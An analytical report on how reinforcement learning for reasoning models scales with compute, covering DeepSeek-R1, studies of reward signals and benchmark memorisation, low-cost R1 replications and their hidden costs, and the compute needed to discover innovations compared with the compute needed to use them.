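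| Chance that one answer is correct | Questions with a correct answer among 16 | Such questions per step (of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 26 |
| 1% | 15% | 4.8 |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 0.5 |
| 0.01% | 0.16% | 0.05 |

At a success rate of 0.01%, the model has to generate about 10,000 answers, each perhaps thousands of tokens long, to get one success. Generating more answers per question helps, but the compute required rises in proportion. A weak model can still learn from easier questions, so the threshold for learning depends on the task as well as the model.

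DeepSeek's early experiments are consistent with this explanation. Reinforcement learning brought no meaningful improvement on AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, in a dense model with 7 billion parameters or a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion. It worked in a dense model with 32 billion parameters and in mixture-of-experts models with 230 and 671 billion. Lack of signal may not fully explain the failures, since DeepSeek also noticed that the small models repeated themselves as their answers got longer.

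However, there is no fixed minimum size, because a small model can benefit if its pretraining has prepared it well for the task. In the same report, Qwen2-Math-7B, a small Alibaba model that specialises in mathematics, scored 22.3% on AIME 2024 after about 10,000 reinforcement learning updates, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own post-trained version.

### R1-Zero and R1

DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero, applying GRPO directly to V3's base model without fine-tuning it first. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. Its answers became much longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, although DeepSeek had rewarded only correct answers and formatting.

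R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English. DeepSeek therefore began R1's training by fine-tuning on a few thousand readable examples, then alternated reinforcement learning with more fine-tuning. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, about the same as OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model. On AIME 2025, whose questions DeepSeek could not have trained on, R1 scored 75% and o1 scored 80%.

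| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

The total is 5.5% of the chip-hours for V3's pretraining. It excludes that pretraining, which produced the model being improved, and the preparatory experiments on a 30-billion-parameter model.

Reinforcement learning has since come to use much more compute. OpenAI used over ten times as much for it in o3 as in o1. In *How far can reasoning models scale* (2025), Epoch AI calculated that if the compute used for reasoning training kept growing tenfold every few months, it would catch up with total training compute within perhaps a year, and its growth would then slow to about fourfold a year. A developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute can match their reinforcement learning if it takes 5% of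 their compute, but not if it takes half.

### Reinforcement learning or distillation at 32 billion parameters

To test whether a smaller model could learn to reason as well by itself, DeepSeek trained two versions of Qwen2.5-32B, a dense model from Alibaba. It trained one with over 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. It only fine-tuned the other, using about 800,000 examples it had prepared for R1, most of which were reasoning examples written by an earlier version of R1.

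| Model and training | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, distillation | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| R1-Zero, reinforcement learning | 77.9 | 95.9 | 75.8 | 50.0 |

Distillation did better on every test. It also took only about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP by the 6ND rule, less than a thousandth of V3's pretraining compute. But it required R1 to be trained first, so the comparison doesn't show that distillation could replace large-scale reinforcement learning at the frontier.

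The table also allows a rough comparison of base models. R1-Zero and the 32-billion-parameter model trained for about the same number of steps and use similar compute per token (37 billion active parameters against 32 billion), but R1-Zero scored 31 points higher on AIME, and its base model has 21 times as many total parameters. Part of the difference may come from answer length, though, because R1-Zero's score jumped after DeepSeek doubled its length limit to 65,536 tokens late in training.

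### Curves with a ceiling

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) used more compute than any other public study of how reinforcement learning scales. Its experiments took more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips, including 100,000 for the longest run. The team mainly trained a dense model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and measured its pass rate, the share of correct answers, on 1,000 similar problems held out from training.

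Unlike loss in pretraining, the pass rate follows an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the initial pass rate, and C is the compute used for reinforcement learning. A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

A method that only halves C_mid has a compute-equivalent gain of 2 at every scale, whereas the gain from a method that raises the ceiling depends on scale. For example, suppose that R₀ is 25%, C_mid is 5,000 GPU-hours and B is 1, and that a new method raises A from 52% to 61%.

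| GPU-hours with the new method | Pass rate | GPU-hours the old method would need | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 37% | 4,000 | 1.6 |
| 5,000 | 43% | 10,000 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 49% | 40,000 | 4 |
| 15,000 | 52% | No amount is enough | No finite value |

Khatri and colleagues measured the two ceilings in this example, one before and one after they switched the model's last layer to more precise arithmetic. The other numbers are invented.

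A different loss function, larger batches, longer answers and a larger model also raised the performance ceiling. Other choices, such as how to average the loss over answers, scale the advantages and keep chips busy while the model generates answers, mostly changed how quickly performance improved.

The division between choices that raise the ceiling and choices that affect efficiency is not clear-cut. Khatri and colleagues combined their best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, then reversed them one at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. Most of these runs reached nearly the same ceiling as the full recipe, including those without the higher-precision arithmetic or the new loss function. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026), which reviews this and later work, lists loss design and precision among the choices that affect efficiency. A change can apparently raise the ceiling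 of a flawed recipe but do little to raise that of a good one. In a larger mixture-of-experts model, however, higher-precision arithmetic helped even with the full recipe.

Raising the limit on answer length from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens and using larger batches each slowed early progress but led to a better final result. A developer with few GPU-hours is therefore right to choose a lower limit and smaller batches, but it will not learn from its own runs what works best with more compute.

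Fitted curves can partly solve this problem. A curve fitted to data from the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the longest run accurately predicted the result at 100,000. But this extrapolates only by a factor of 2, and the fits leave out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, where progress is irregular. The method reduces the compute needed to choose between recipes, but it still requires runs that many academic groups can't afford.

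### Studies that vary the base model

Khatri and colleagues also applied ScaleRL to Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model from Meta with 17 billion active parameters. It had a much higher performance ceiling than the 8-billion-parameter model and outperformed it with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. That comparison excludes pretraining compute, so it doesn't show that the larger model needed less compute overall.

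Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, varied both stages in a setting where they could afford many runs. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human chess games, taught them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and then used GRPO to train them on chess puzzles. A model earned a reward only if every move in its solution was correct. Across 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, the share of puzzles solved on the first attempt followed

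score = f(L) + g(N, T) · log₁₀(C_RL/C_ref)

L is the pretraining loss, N the number of parameters, T the number of pretraining tokens, and C_RL the compute for reinforcement learning. C_ref is a fixed reference amount. The first term, f, is higher for models with a lower pretraining loss. The slope, g, rises with T and, more weakly, with N.

A better-pretrained model therefore has a higher score at the reference amount of reinforcement learning and also gains more from each tenfold increase. If two developers with unequally pretrained models use the same amount of reinforcement learning, the gap between their scores widens as that amount grows. The best way to divide compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning also depends on the total. For the model with 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as total compute grew.

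The team found the same pattern in a 1-billion-parameter language model that they trained on mathematical text and tested after 10 to 200 billion tokens. This is the most direct evidence that the benefit of reinforcement learning grows with pretraining compute. But it comes from small models, and the straight-line formula must fail as scores approach their ceiling. Shen and colleagues, for example, found flatter slopes on easy puzzles.

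### A tenfold gain over pretraining

In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated how much more pretraining compute would have produced the same improvement as the switch to reasoning models. They fitted a curve of benchmark scores against pretraining compute for OpenAI's GPT models and used it to calculate the compute-equivalent gain of o1 over GPT-4o, its likely base.

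On a set of difficult science questions, the gain was about 9. Across three benchmarks and several pairs of OpenAI and Anthropic models, it ranged from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of about 10. The reasoning models probably took less than 20% more training compute than their base models, so the improvement was large relative to the added compute.

Only part of the gain comes from training, because reasoning models also write much longer answers. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 10 to 20 times as many tokens with extended thinking on as with it off. Ho and Berg attribute roughly half the improvement to training and half to longer thinking, or a factor of about 3 each. Longer thinking takes extra compute every time somebody uses the model, which is a particular burden for a company already short of chips for serving.

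The estimate covers mostly mathematics and science, where answers are easy to check. About a tenth of the benchmarks that Ho and Berg examined showed essentially no improvement. They also had to guess which base model each reasoning model was built on, and they did not account for other algorithmic progress. Most important, the estimate applies only to base models of roughly GPT-4o's size, so it doesn't show whether a developer with a hundredth of the compute would also have gained a factor of 10.

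Broader data are consistent with a large effect from reinforcement learning for reasoning, but can't isolate it. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, the best models' scores on a combined index rose about 8 points per year before April 2024 and 15 points per year afterwards. But the change came five months before OpenAI released o1, so reasoning models can't explain all of it.

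### New abilities or better odds

Reinforcement learning might teach a model to solve problems it previously could not solve, or it might only make the model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. If it only improves reliability, pretraining limits which problems the model can solve, and a developer with a weak base model cannot overcome that limit with more reinforcement learning.

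In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on competition mathematics and tested it on new problems of the same kind.

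| Training steps | Solved in one attempt (pass@1) | Solved in 256 attempts (pass@256) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The model became almost three times as likely to be right on one attempt, but the range of problems it could solve shrank slightly. Other models with 7 to 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. One base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once. After reinforcement learning, it solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. But a model distilled from R1 beat its base model at every number of attempts tested.

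One objection is that a base model may guess the right number if it gets hundreds of attempts. But Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems and found that it was usually valid. Guessing also can't explain the programming results, because a program has to pass a whole set of tests.

A more serious objection is that the training was too short. Khatri and colleagues describe ProRL, a project that trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps on a mixture of reasoning tasks and found solution strategies that the base model lacked. The training took about 16,000 GPU-hours, which would cost about $32,000 at $2 an hour. If this result holds in general, a developer that can pay for a long training run can add new abilities to a small model. Yue and colleagues left open whether a model trained with much more reinforcement learning would eventually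 overtake the base model.

Other replies to the "no new abilities" result change the test or the training. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* lists counting an answer only if the reasoning is also correct, adding solutions from outside the model to the training, and letting the model interact with its environment over several turns. The result may therefore apply mainly to short training on single questions, where the model learns only from its own answers.

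Shen and colleagues found both effects in chess. On easy puzzles, training mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move with a probability below 5% into the model's top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves. This "discovery" partly supports Yue and colleagues, since a move with a probability of 4% will probably turn up within 20 attempts. If the original odds were one in a million, improving them would differ little in practice from adding an ability, but GRPO with 16 answers per question would hardly ever sample such a rare correct answer.

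### Why nobody has a clean curve

No study yet shows how the compute-equivalent gain from reinforcement learning for reasoning changes with compute. Forethought also concludes that none exists, but considers it rather likely that the gain depends strongly on scale.

The first difficulty is deciding which compute to count. Pretraining, reinforcement learning and longer answers all improve performance, and each can partly replace the others. Even within reinforcement learning, *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) points out that more informative checks, such as having a second model grade each reasoning step, use more compute. Chip-hours are a poor substitute for FLOP because generating answers uses chips much less efficiently than pretraining does.

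The measured gain also depends on the choice of test. On problems like those in training, the ceiling on pass rates can mean that the gain has no finite value. Forethought suspects that reinforcement learning mainly improves performance on unfamiliar tasks, for which there is no agreed measure.

Performance can also jump, as R1-Zero's did when DeepSeek allowed longer answers. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that in earlier work on simpler agents, performance at higher compute was hard to predict because the performance curves were not smooth.

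A proper test would pretrain base models of many sizes on the same kind of data, apply several amounts of reinforcement learning to each, and compare them with models given more pretraining instead. The chess experiments come closest, but their largest pretraining runs used 6.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 50,000 times less than V3's. Shen and colleagues also measured the benefit in puzzles solved rather than equivalent compute.

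## Low-budget replications of DeepSeek-R1

R1's reinforcement learning and fine-tuning data cost DeepSeek about $294,000. In the first months of 2025, small research groups announced comparable reasoning models for a few thousand dollars, a few hundred, or as little as $9. If reasoning ability is that cheap, compute-constrained developers don't need the leaders' bigger budgets for this part of training.

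Some of these groups ran reinforcement learning on small models. Others instead fine-tuned a mid-sized model on a stronger model's reasoning traces (its written-out steps). "Replication of R1" is a loose label for the second group, since some of them were trying to match OpenAI's o1-preview.

### Reinforcement learning on small models

*TinyZero*, from the University of California, Berkeley, is the most famous of these projects and the narrowest. It trained small Qwen models on multiplication and Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For less than $30, a model with 3 billion parameters learned to search for solutions and check them. The headline in The Independent was "DeepSeek AI replicated for just $30 using Countdown game", but Jiayi Pan, who led the project, said in comments quoted by Mindplex that the team had validated the method only on Countdown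 and not on general reasoning. Pan also said a model with 0.5 billion parameters just guessed and stopped, while models with 1.5 billion or more learned to revise their work.

Luo, Tan and colleagues attempted a more ambitious replication, DeepScaleR, which they trained on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. They estimated that repeating DeepSeek's procedure directly, with long answers and about 8,000 training steps, would take at least 70,000 hours on Nvidia A100 chips even for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, or about $83,000 at the price they paid. They used only 3,800 hours by starting from a small Qwen model that DeepSeek had already fine-tuned on R1's outputs and by keeping answers short at first. They raised the limit to 16,000 tokens after 1,040 steps and to 24,000 after 1,520.

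Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2026), in *Tina*, started from the same distilled model and cut the cost much further with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA freezes the model's original parameters. For each large matrix W, it trains two thin matrices, A and B, and adds their product, so the layer computes Wx + ABx instead of Wx. A 2,000-by-2,000 W has 4 million parameters, but A and B with a rank of 32 have only 128,000 in total. The team trained on two Nvidia L40S chips, which rent for about $1 an hour each.

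Open-Reasoner-Zero and SimpleRL-Zoo stayed closer to R1-Zero and applied reinforcement learning directly to open base models.

### Fine-tuning on a stronger model's reasoning

NovaSky's *Sky-T1*, also from Berkeley, came out shortly before R1. The team collected 17,000 traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model from Alibaba. They discarded traces with wrong answers, used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to clean up the formatting, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the result.

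In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) needed only 1,000 reasoning traces, all from Google's Gemini. They also made the trained model think longer by replacing the marker that ends its reasoning with the word "Wait". This raised its AIME 2024 score from 50.0% to 56.7% but used more compute for every answer.

| Project | Starting model | Training data | Hardware | Cost | AIME 2024, before → after |
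|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | R1-distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 40,000 problems | 3,800 A100-hours | $4,500 | 28.8 → 43.1 |
| Tina | Same as DeepScaleR | 7,000 problems | Two L40S chips | $9 | 28.8 → 43.3 |
| Sky-T1 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 17,000 traces | Eight H100s for 19 hours | $450 | 16.7 → 43.3 |
| s1 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 1,000 traces | 16 H100s for 26 minutes | About $20 | 26.7 → 50.0 |

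The s1 cost applies Sky-T1's price per chip-hour, and Tina's "before" score is the one that Luo and colleagues measured.

In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) improved the same Qwen model the most, from 16.5% to 63.3%, with 800 traces from R1 and two other reasoning models. They chose traces partly by counting words such as "check", "verify" and "perhaps", on the theory that good reasoning includes doubt and self-correction. Correct answers seem to matter less than one would expect, since only 53.6% of s1's training traces ended in the right answer.

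That is hard to explain if the model was learning mathematics from the traces. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that pretraining had already exposed the model to a great deal of reasoning, and that fine-tuning only activated its ability to reason. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) similarly describes reasoning ability as "latent in pretrained weights".

### What the advertised costs leave out

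Tina is the easiest case to calculate, because DeepSeek published the costs of the models behind it.

| Cost | Amount | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Training and testing the best version of Tina | $9 | $9 |
| All other experiments in the Tina paper | $789 | $798 |
| Training R1, whose outputs taught the starting model | $294,000 | $294,798 |
| Training V3, the model beneath R1 | $5,576,000 | $5,870,798 |

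The total is about 650,000 times the advertised $9. It still leaves out Alibaba's pretraining of the small Qwen model and DeepSeek's preparatory experiments. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) notes that DeepSeek's report on R1 describes two approaches that failed early, and the breakdown of the $294,000 has no entry for them.

A fair objection is that this arithmetic includes costs Tina's developers didn't have to pay. DeepSeek released its models to everyone, and if every project that used them counted the whole $5.9 million, the same money would be counted thousands of times. Improving a small model that someone else has trained does cost about nine dollars, but that figure doesn't show what it would cost to reach the same result without DeepSeek.

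The fine-tuning projects also depended on the compute that other developers had used for pretraining. If s1's chips ran as fast as the H100s that Meta used for Llama 3.1, its fine-tuning took about 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. By the 6ND rule, pretraining a dense 32-billion-parameter model takes 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP per trillion tokens, about 20,000 times as much, and Muennighoff and colleagues say that pretraining spans trillions of tokens.

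Choosing the examples also took work that the headline costs don't include. Muennighoff and colleagues used Gemini to generate 59,000 traces before picking their 1,000. Ye and colleagues began with tens of millions of problems, discarded those a small model could solve within four attempts, and ran a stronger model 32 times on each remaining problem.

The $450 covers only NovaSky's final run. The team first tried models with 7 and 14 billion parameters and got only modest improvements. When it added programming examples to the 32-billion-parameter model's training data, the model's AIME score fell from 43.3% to 36.7%, and the team had to find a better mixture. Muennighoff and colleagues also trained a model on all 59,000 traces for comparison, which took 394 H100-hours, 56 times as many as s1 itself.

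### Random rewards and memorised questions

In mid-2025, *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) raised doubts about what reinforcement learning had been teaching these models. It found that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B using GRPO with random rewards raised the model's score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, by 21.4 percentage points. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points.

Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so the improvement must come from something already in the model. Shao and colleagues point to GRPO's clip function, which limits how far one training step can change a probability. If the limit is a 20% increase, a word's probability can rise from 2% to only 2.4%, but it can rise from 85% to 100% without hitting the limit. Over many steps, random rewards can therefore strengthen tendencies that were already strong.

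One such habit of Qwen's is working through mathematics problems by writing computer code, even though it can't run the code. According to Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, the share of answers that used code rose from about 65% to over 90% with spurious rewards, and answers with code were more often correct. Other models lack this habit. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such studies, reports that Llama and OLMo2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, improved little or got worse.

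Another explanation is that Qwen's training data included the test questions. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 question and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. The Qwen model completed no questions this way on a benchmark released after Qwen2.5. The team then generated random arithmetic problems that couldn't have been in any model's training data. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen's results on these problems, while random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain.

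Random rewards must do more than help models recall leaked questions, which Wu and colleagues conclude is their main effect on Qwen. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an early version of OLMo-2 with random rewards on prompts that contained only meaningless tokens and an instruction to solve the mathematics problem. There was no problem to recall, yet accuracy on held-out questions rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. The researchers saw the same pattern in Qwen and Llama. In their account, the instruction prompts the model to do something useful that it can already do, and some of the random updates happen to reinforce it. *Checking the Checkers* considers the question open, partly because the studies used different prompts and settings.

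Memorisation and behaviours the model already had make a rise in a Qwen model's score weak evidence that it has learned to reason better. Poor baselines weaken that evidence further. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models did much worse on questions in the official chat format, so part of the apparent gain came from adapting to the format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat a few worked examples in the prompt, which require no training.

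Tina, one of the replications, shows a similar effect. Wang and colleagues rewarded one version only for the form of its answers, not their correctness. It averaged 50.6% across six benchmarks, compared with 49.5% for the version rewarded for both, but it needed 850 training steps instead of 500. They hypothesize that cheap training of this kind teaches the model how to lay out its reasoning without changing its knowledge.

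Correct rewards made a difference in Wu and colleagues' clean test, and the fine-tuning results aren't just recall either. GAIR-NLP's *LIMO* (2025), the project's code page, reports that an early LIMO model scored 44.6% on AIME 2025, which was held after Qwen2.5 came out. The original Qwen model scored only 16.5% on the previous year's questions.

### Thirty questions

AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. For a model that scores 43% with one attempt per question, the 95% margin of error is about 18 points either way. Muennighoff and colleagues compared training on all 59,000 traces with training on the 1,000 they chose, and their 95% interval for the difference ran from 13 points worse to 20 points better for the larger set.

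The scores do vary this much. When Wang and colleagues changed only the rank of the LoRA matrices, AIME 2024 scores ranged from 20.0% to 46.7%, while the averages over six benchmarks stayed between 47.0% and 48.9%. They also reported the best checkpoint of each run, which favours lucky results. Before any extra training, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scores 16.7% in one project's test and 26.7% in another's, as the main table above shows.

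Claims that DeepScaleR and Sky-T1 beat o1-preview depend on which score is used for o1-preview. Both models score about 43%, which is above the 40.0% their developers used for o1-preview but below the 44.6% that Muennighoff et al. and Ye et al. give.

Outside mathematics, the difference is larger than noise. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Sky-T1 scored 56.8% and s1 59.6%, while o1-preview scored between 73% and 75%. LIMO did best, rising from 48.0% to 70.7% after training on mathematics alone, so reasoning habits can carry over to other subjects. But the same Qwen model fell to 42.9% when Ye and colleagues fine-tuned it on OpenThoughts, a public collection of 114,000 R1 traces that also covers science and programming.

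### The starting model matters most

Ye and colleagues also ran the most useful experiment for judging who can benefit from cheap fine-tuning. They gave the same 800 examples to different models:

| Starting model | AIME 2024 after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 2.5% |
| Qwen1.5, 32 billion parameters | 9.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 63.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion parameters | 68.3% |

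The two models with 32 billion parameters have the same architecture, but Alibaba pretrained the newer one on better data, with more mathematics and code. After identical fine-tuning, their scores differed by 54 points. A few hundred examples therefore help a developer a lot if its model is well pretrained, and hardly at all otherwise. This resembles a gain with a crossover point, although model size and pretraining data both vary in the table, and the test's floor may hide small improvements.

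DeepScaleR and Tina got past this limit with just 1.5 billion parameters because their starting model had already learned from DeepSeek's 800,000 examples, a thousand times as many as Ye and colleagues used. A small model can evidently learn to reason, but it needs far more training examples from a large one.

### Larger replications and the frontier

More compute brought other groups closer to R1, but only those that built on R1's outputs matched it. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists several projects that used reinforcement learning on models with 32 billion parameters. VAPO had the best result among those that started from the Qwen2.5-32B base model, scoring 60.4% on AIME 2024. DeepSeek's attempt with the same base model had scored 47.0%, so better methods helped a good deal. R1, with its much larger base model, scored 79.8%. Skywork-OR1 scored 79.7% at the smaller size, but it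 started from a Qwen model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 and that already scored 72.6%.

The Huawei-led project that post-trained DeepSeek's V4 models in 2026 had far more hardware, but it too began with a model that another company had pretrained.

Even a perfect copy of R1 would now be nearly two years behind the frontier. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a high score is weak evidence of how well a model would handle a week-long programming task. Developers now train models directly on longer tasks, as DeepSeek did for V4.1-Flash using simulated computer environments, and none of the low-budget replications attempted anything similar.

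R1's habit of writing long solutions and checking its own work proved cheap to copy. A developer could train a good model to do this in half an hour, using examples from a stronger model. The knowledge that makes the habit useful came from pretraining, which no $30 project reproduced. These projects therefore greatly widened access to reasoning models, but each depended on a larger developer to release a base model or sell access to a teacher model.

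## Compute to discover an innovation and compute to use it

The groups that copied R1's reasoning for a few hundred dollars didn't have to find out which training methods work, because DeepSeek had already run the experiments and published the results. Discovery compute is the compute researchers use in experiments to find an innovation and confirm that it works. Execution compute is the compute a developer needs to train a model that gets the full benefit of a known innovation.

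The transformer took far less compute to discover than developers now use to train it. The training runs in the 2017 paper that introduced it took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in total, including ablations. The researchers used one machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips, which could have done that much arithmetic in under six days at full speed. But the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute, so developers have to train very large models to get the most out of it. DeepSeek-V3's pretraining took about 80,000 times as much compute as the original experiments, and today's largest pretraining runs, which Mohri and colleagues put near 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, take about 12 million times as much as those experiments.

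An innovation can also take a lot of compute to discover but little to use. The experiments behind the Chinchilla scaling laws took about 10²³ FLOP, over 2,600 times as much as the experiments behind the transformer. Any developer can apply the result at any scale by choosing a different number of parameters and training tokens.

### Thirty-six innovations

Both estimates of discovery compute come from *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025). Barnett listed 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and, for each one, added up the compute of the training runs in the publication that introduced it. The table shows some of these innovations.

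| Innovation | Year | Compute in the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP |
| SwiGLU | 2020 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP |
| Rotary position encoding | 2021 | 9.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | 6.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP |
| Chinchilla scaling laws | 2022 | 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Multi-head latent attention | 2024 | 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Multi-token prediction | 2024 | 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP |

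Nine of the 36 innovations took negligible compute to discover. Eight of these are faster ways of doing the same calculation, so researchers can test them without training a whole model, though the tests may still need a lot of hardware. In 2021, one team used chips with the combined speed of about 480 H100s to test a method for splitting a model across a cluster.

For the other 27, the compute used in experiments grew about 2.5-fold a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.9 to 3.4. Chip performance per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were also spending more money. The compute used in training runs grew faster still, by four to five times a year according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Discovering an innovation therefore took less compute relative to a training run that used it, but became more expensive for a laboratory with a fixed budget.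 Barnett calculates that if the trend continues, a typical innovation in 2028 will take 10²⁴ FLOP of experiments.

Barnett also worked out how many of the innovations researchers could have developed with limited compute, in order to assess legal caps. A laboratory with little money faces similar limits. A cap at the compute used to train GPT-2 would still have allowed about half of the innovations, and so would a cap of eight H100s. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

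That conclusion fits older innovations better than recent ones. The 18 innovations that took the least compute each needed less than 10²¹ FLOP, and none of the eight innovations from 2024 is among them. The two limits also rule out different innovations. Six of those 18 used more hardware than eight H100s, so a laboratory with little compute and few chips could have developed only about a third of the 36 in the catalogue. Barnett has no hardware figures for 13 innovations, 12 of which are in the half that took more compute, so the result for the eight-chip limit may also be too optimistic. A laboratory could make up for some of this by running its chips for longer, but eight H100s at 40% of peak speed need about a year for 10²³ FLOP.

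The catalogue leaves out two large uses of compute, as Barnett acknowledges: failed experiments that researchers didn't publish, and later work by other teams to confirm that an innovation still helps at larger scale. The figures are therefore a lower bound on the compute that researchers used. The compute they needed could be lower than these figures, because researchers who had less might have managed with fewer or smaller experiments.

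Some projects have reported how much compute their failures took. *LinMix* (2026), a method for choosing the mix of training text, used about 34,000 GPU-hours for its reported experiments and 51,000 for the whole project, including preliminary work and failed jobs. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) attributes about a tenth of the speech model Moshi's development compute to failed runs. Counting this extra compute changes the totals by much less than the differences in Barnett's table, but both projects succeeded. If nine out of ten ideas fail, the compute per success could be many times what the successful project used.

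### Curves that cross

Gundlach and colleagues point out that small laboratories may also reject a scale-dependent method because it looks modest or even harmful in small tests. The next table shows an invented example. The old method has a reducible loss of (C/10²⁰)^(-0.05) and the new one (C/10²⁰)^(-0.06), so their curves cross at 10²⁰ FLOP. The last column shows the multiple of the new method's compute that the old method would need to match it.

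| Compute | Old method's loss | New method's loss | Difference | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ FLOP | 1.41 | 1.51 | 7.2% worse | 0.25 |
| 10¹⁸ FLOP | 1.26 | 1.32 | 4.7% worse | 0.40 |
| 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1.12 | 1.15 | 2.3% worse | 0.63 |
| 10²⁰ FLOP | 1.00 | 1.00 | None | 1 |
| 10²² FLOP | 0.79 | 0.76 | 4.5% better | 2.5 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 0.63 | 0.58 | 8.8% better | 6.3 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 0.50 | 0.44 | 13% better | 16 |

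A laboratory that runs one test at 10¹⁹ FLOP will reject the new method. At 10²² FLOP the method is clearly useful, but bad tuning could still hide its advantage. At 10²⁶ FLOP, even a poorly implemented version would probably outperform the old method.

Forethought makes this last point about scale-dependent methods in general. A new method usually has to beat a baseline that researchers have tuned carefully, and a larger gain leaves more room for mistakes. In Forethought's example, a badly built transformer in 2026 might be only 100 times as efficient as an LSTM instead of 1,000 times, but the improvement would still be obvious. Developers with large budgets therefore need less skill to find such methods.

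The history of the transformer doesn't support the strongest version of this argument. The transformer is the largest known scale-dependent gain, but it was already 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM at about 10¹⁵ FLOP, so nobody needed a lot of compute to notice its advantage. Data filtering is a better example of a ranking that reverses with scale, since Mohri and colleagues found that unfiltered text gave worse results in small runs and better ones in large enough runs. There may be more cases like this, but methods that researchers dropped after one small test rarely appear in the literature.

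### Predicting large runs from small ones

A small laboratory can discover a useful method without seeing any benefit in its own tests, as long as those tests predict how the method will perform in a large run. In the invented example, the new method's disadvantage shrinks by about 2.4 percentage points with each tenfold increase in compute. A researcher who tests both methods at 10¹⁷, 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁹ FLOP can extend this trend and predict that the curves will cross near 10²⁰ FLOP. The six runs take about 2.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in total, roughly half as much as the original transformer experiments.

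Laboratories make such predictions with a series of models of increasing size:

1. They train several small models with each method, and give each model a suitable number of tokens for its size.
2. They fit a scaling law to each method's results.
3. They extend the curves to the planned size and compare them.
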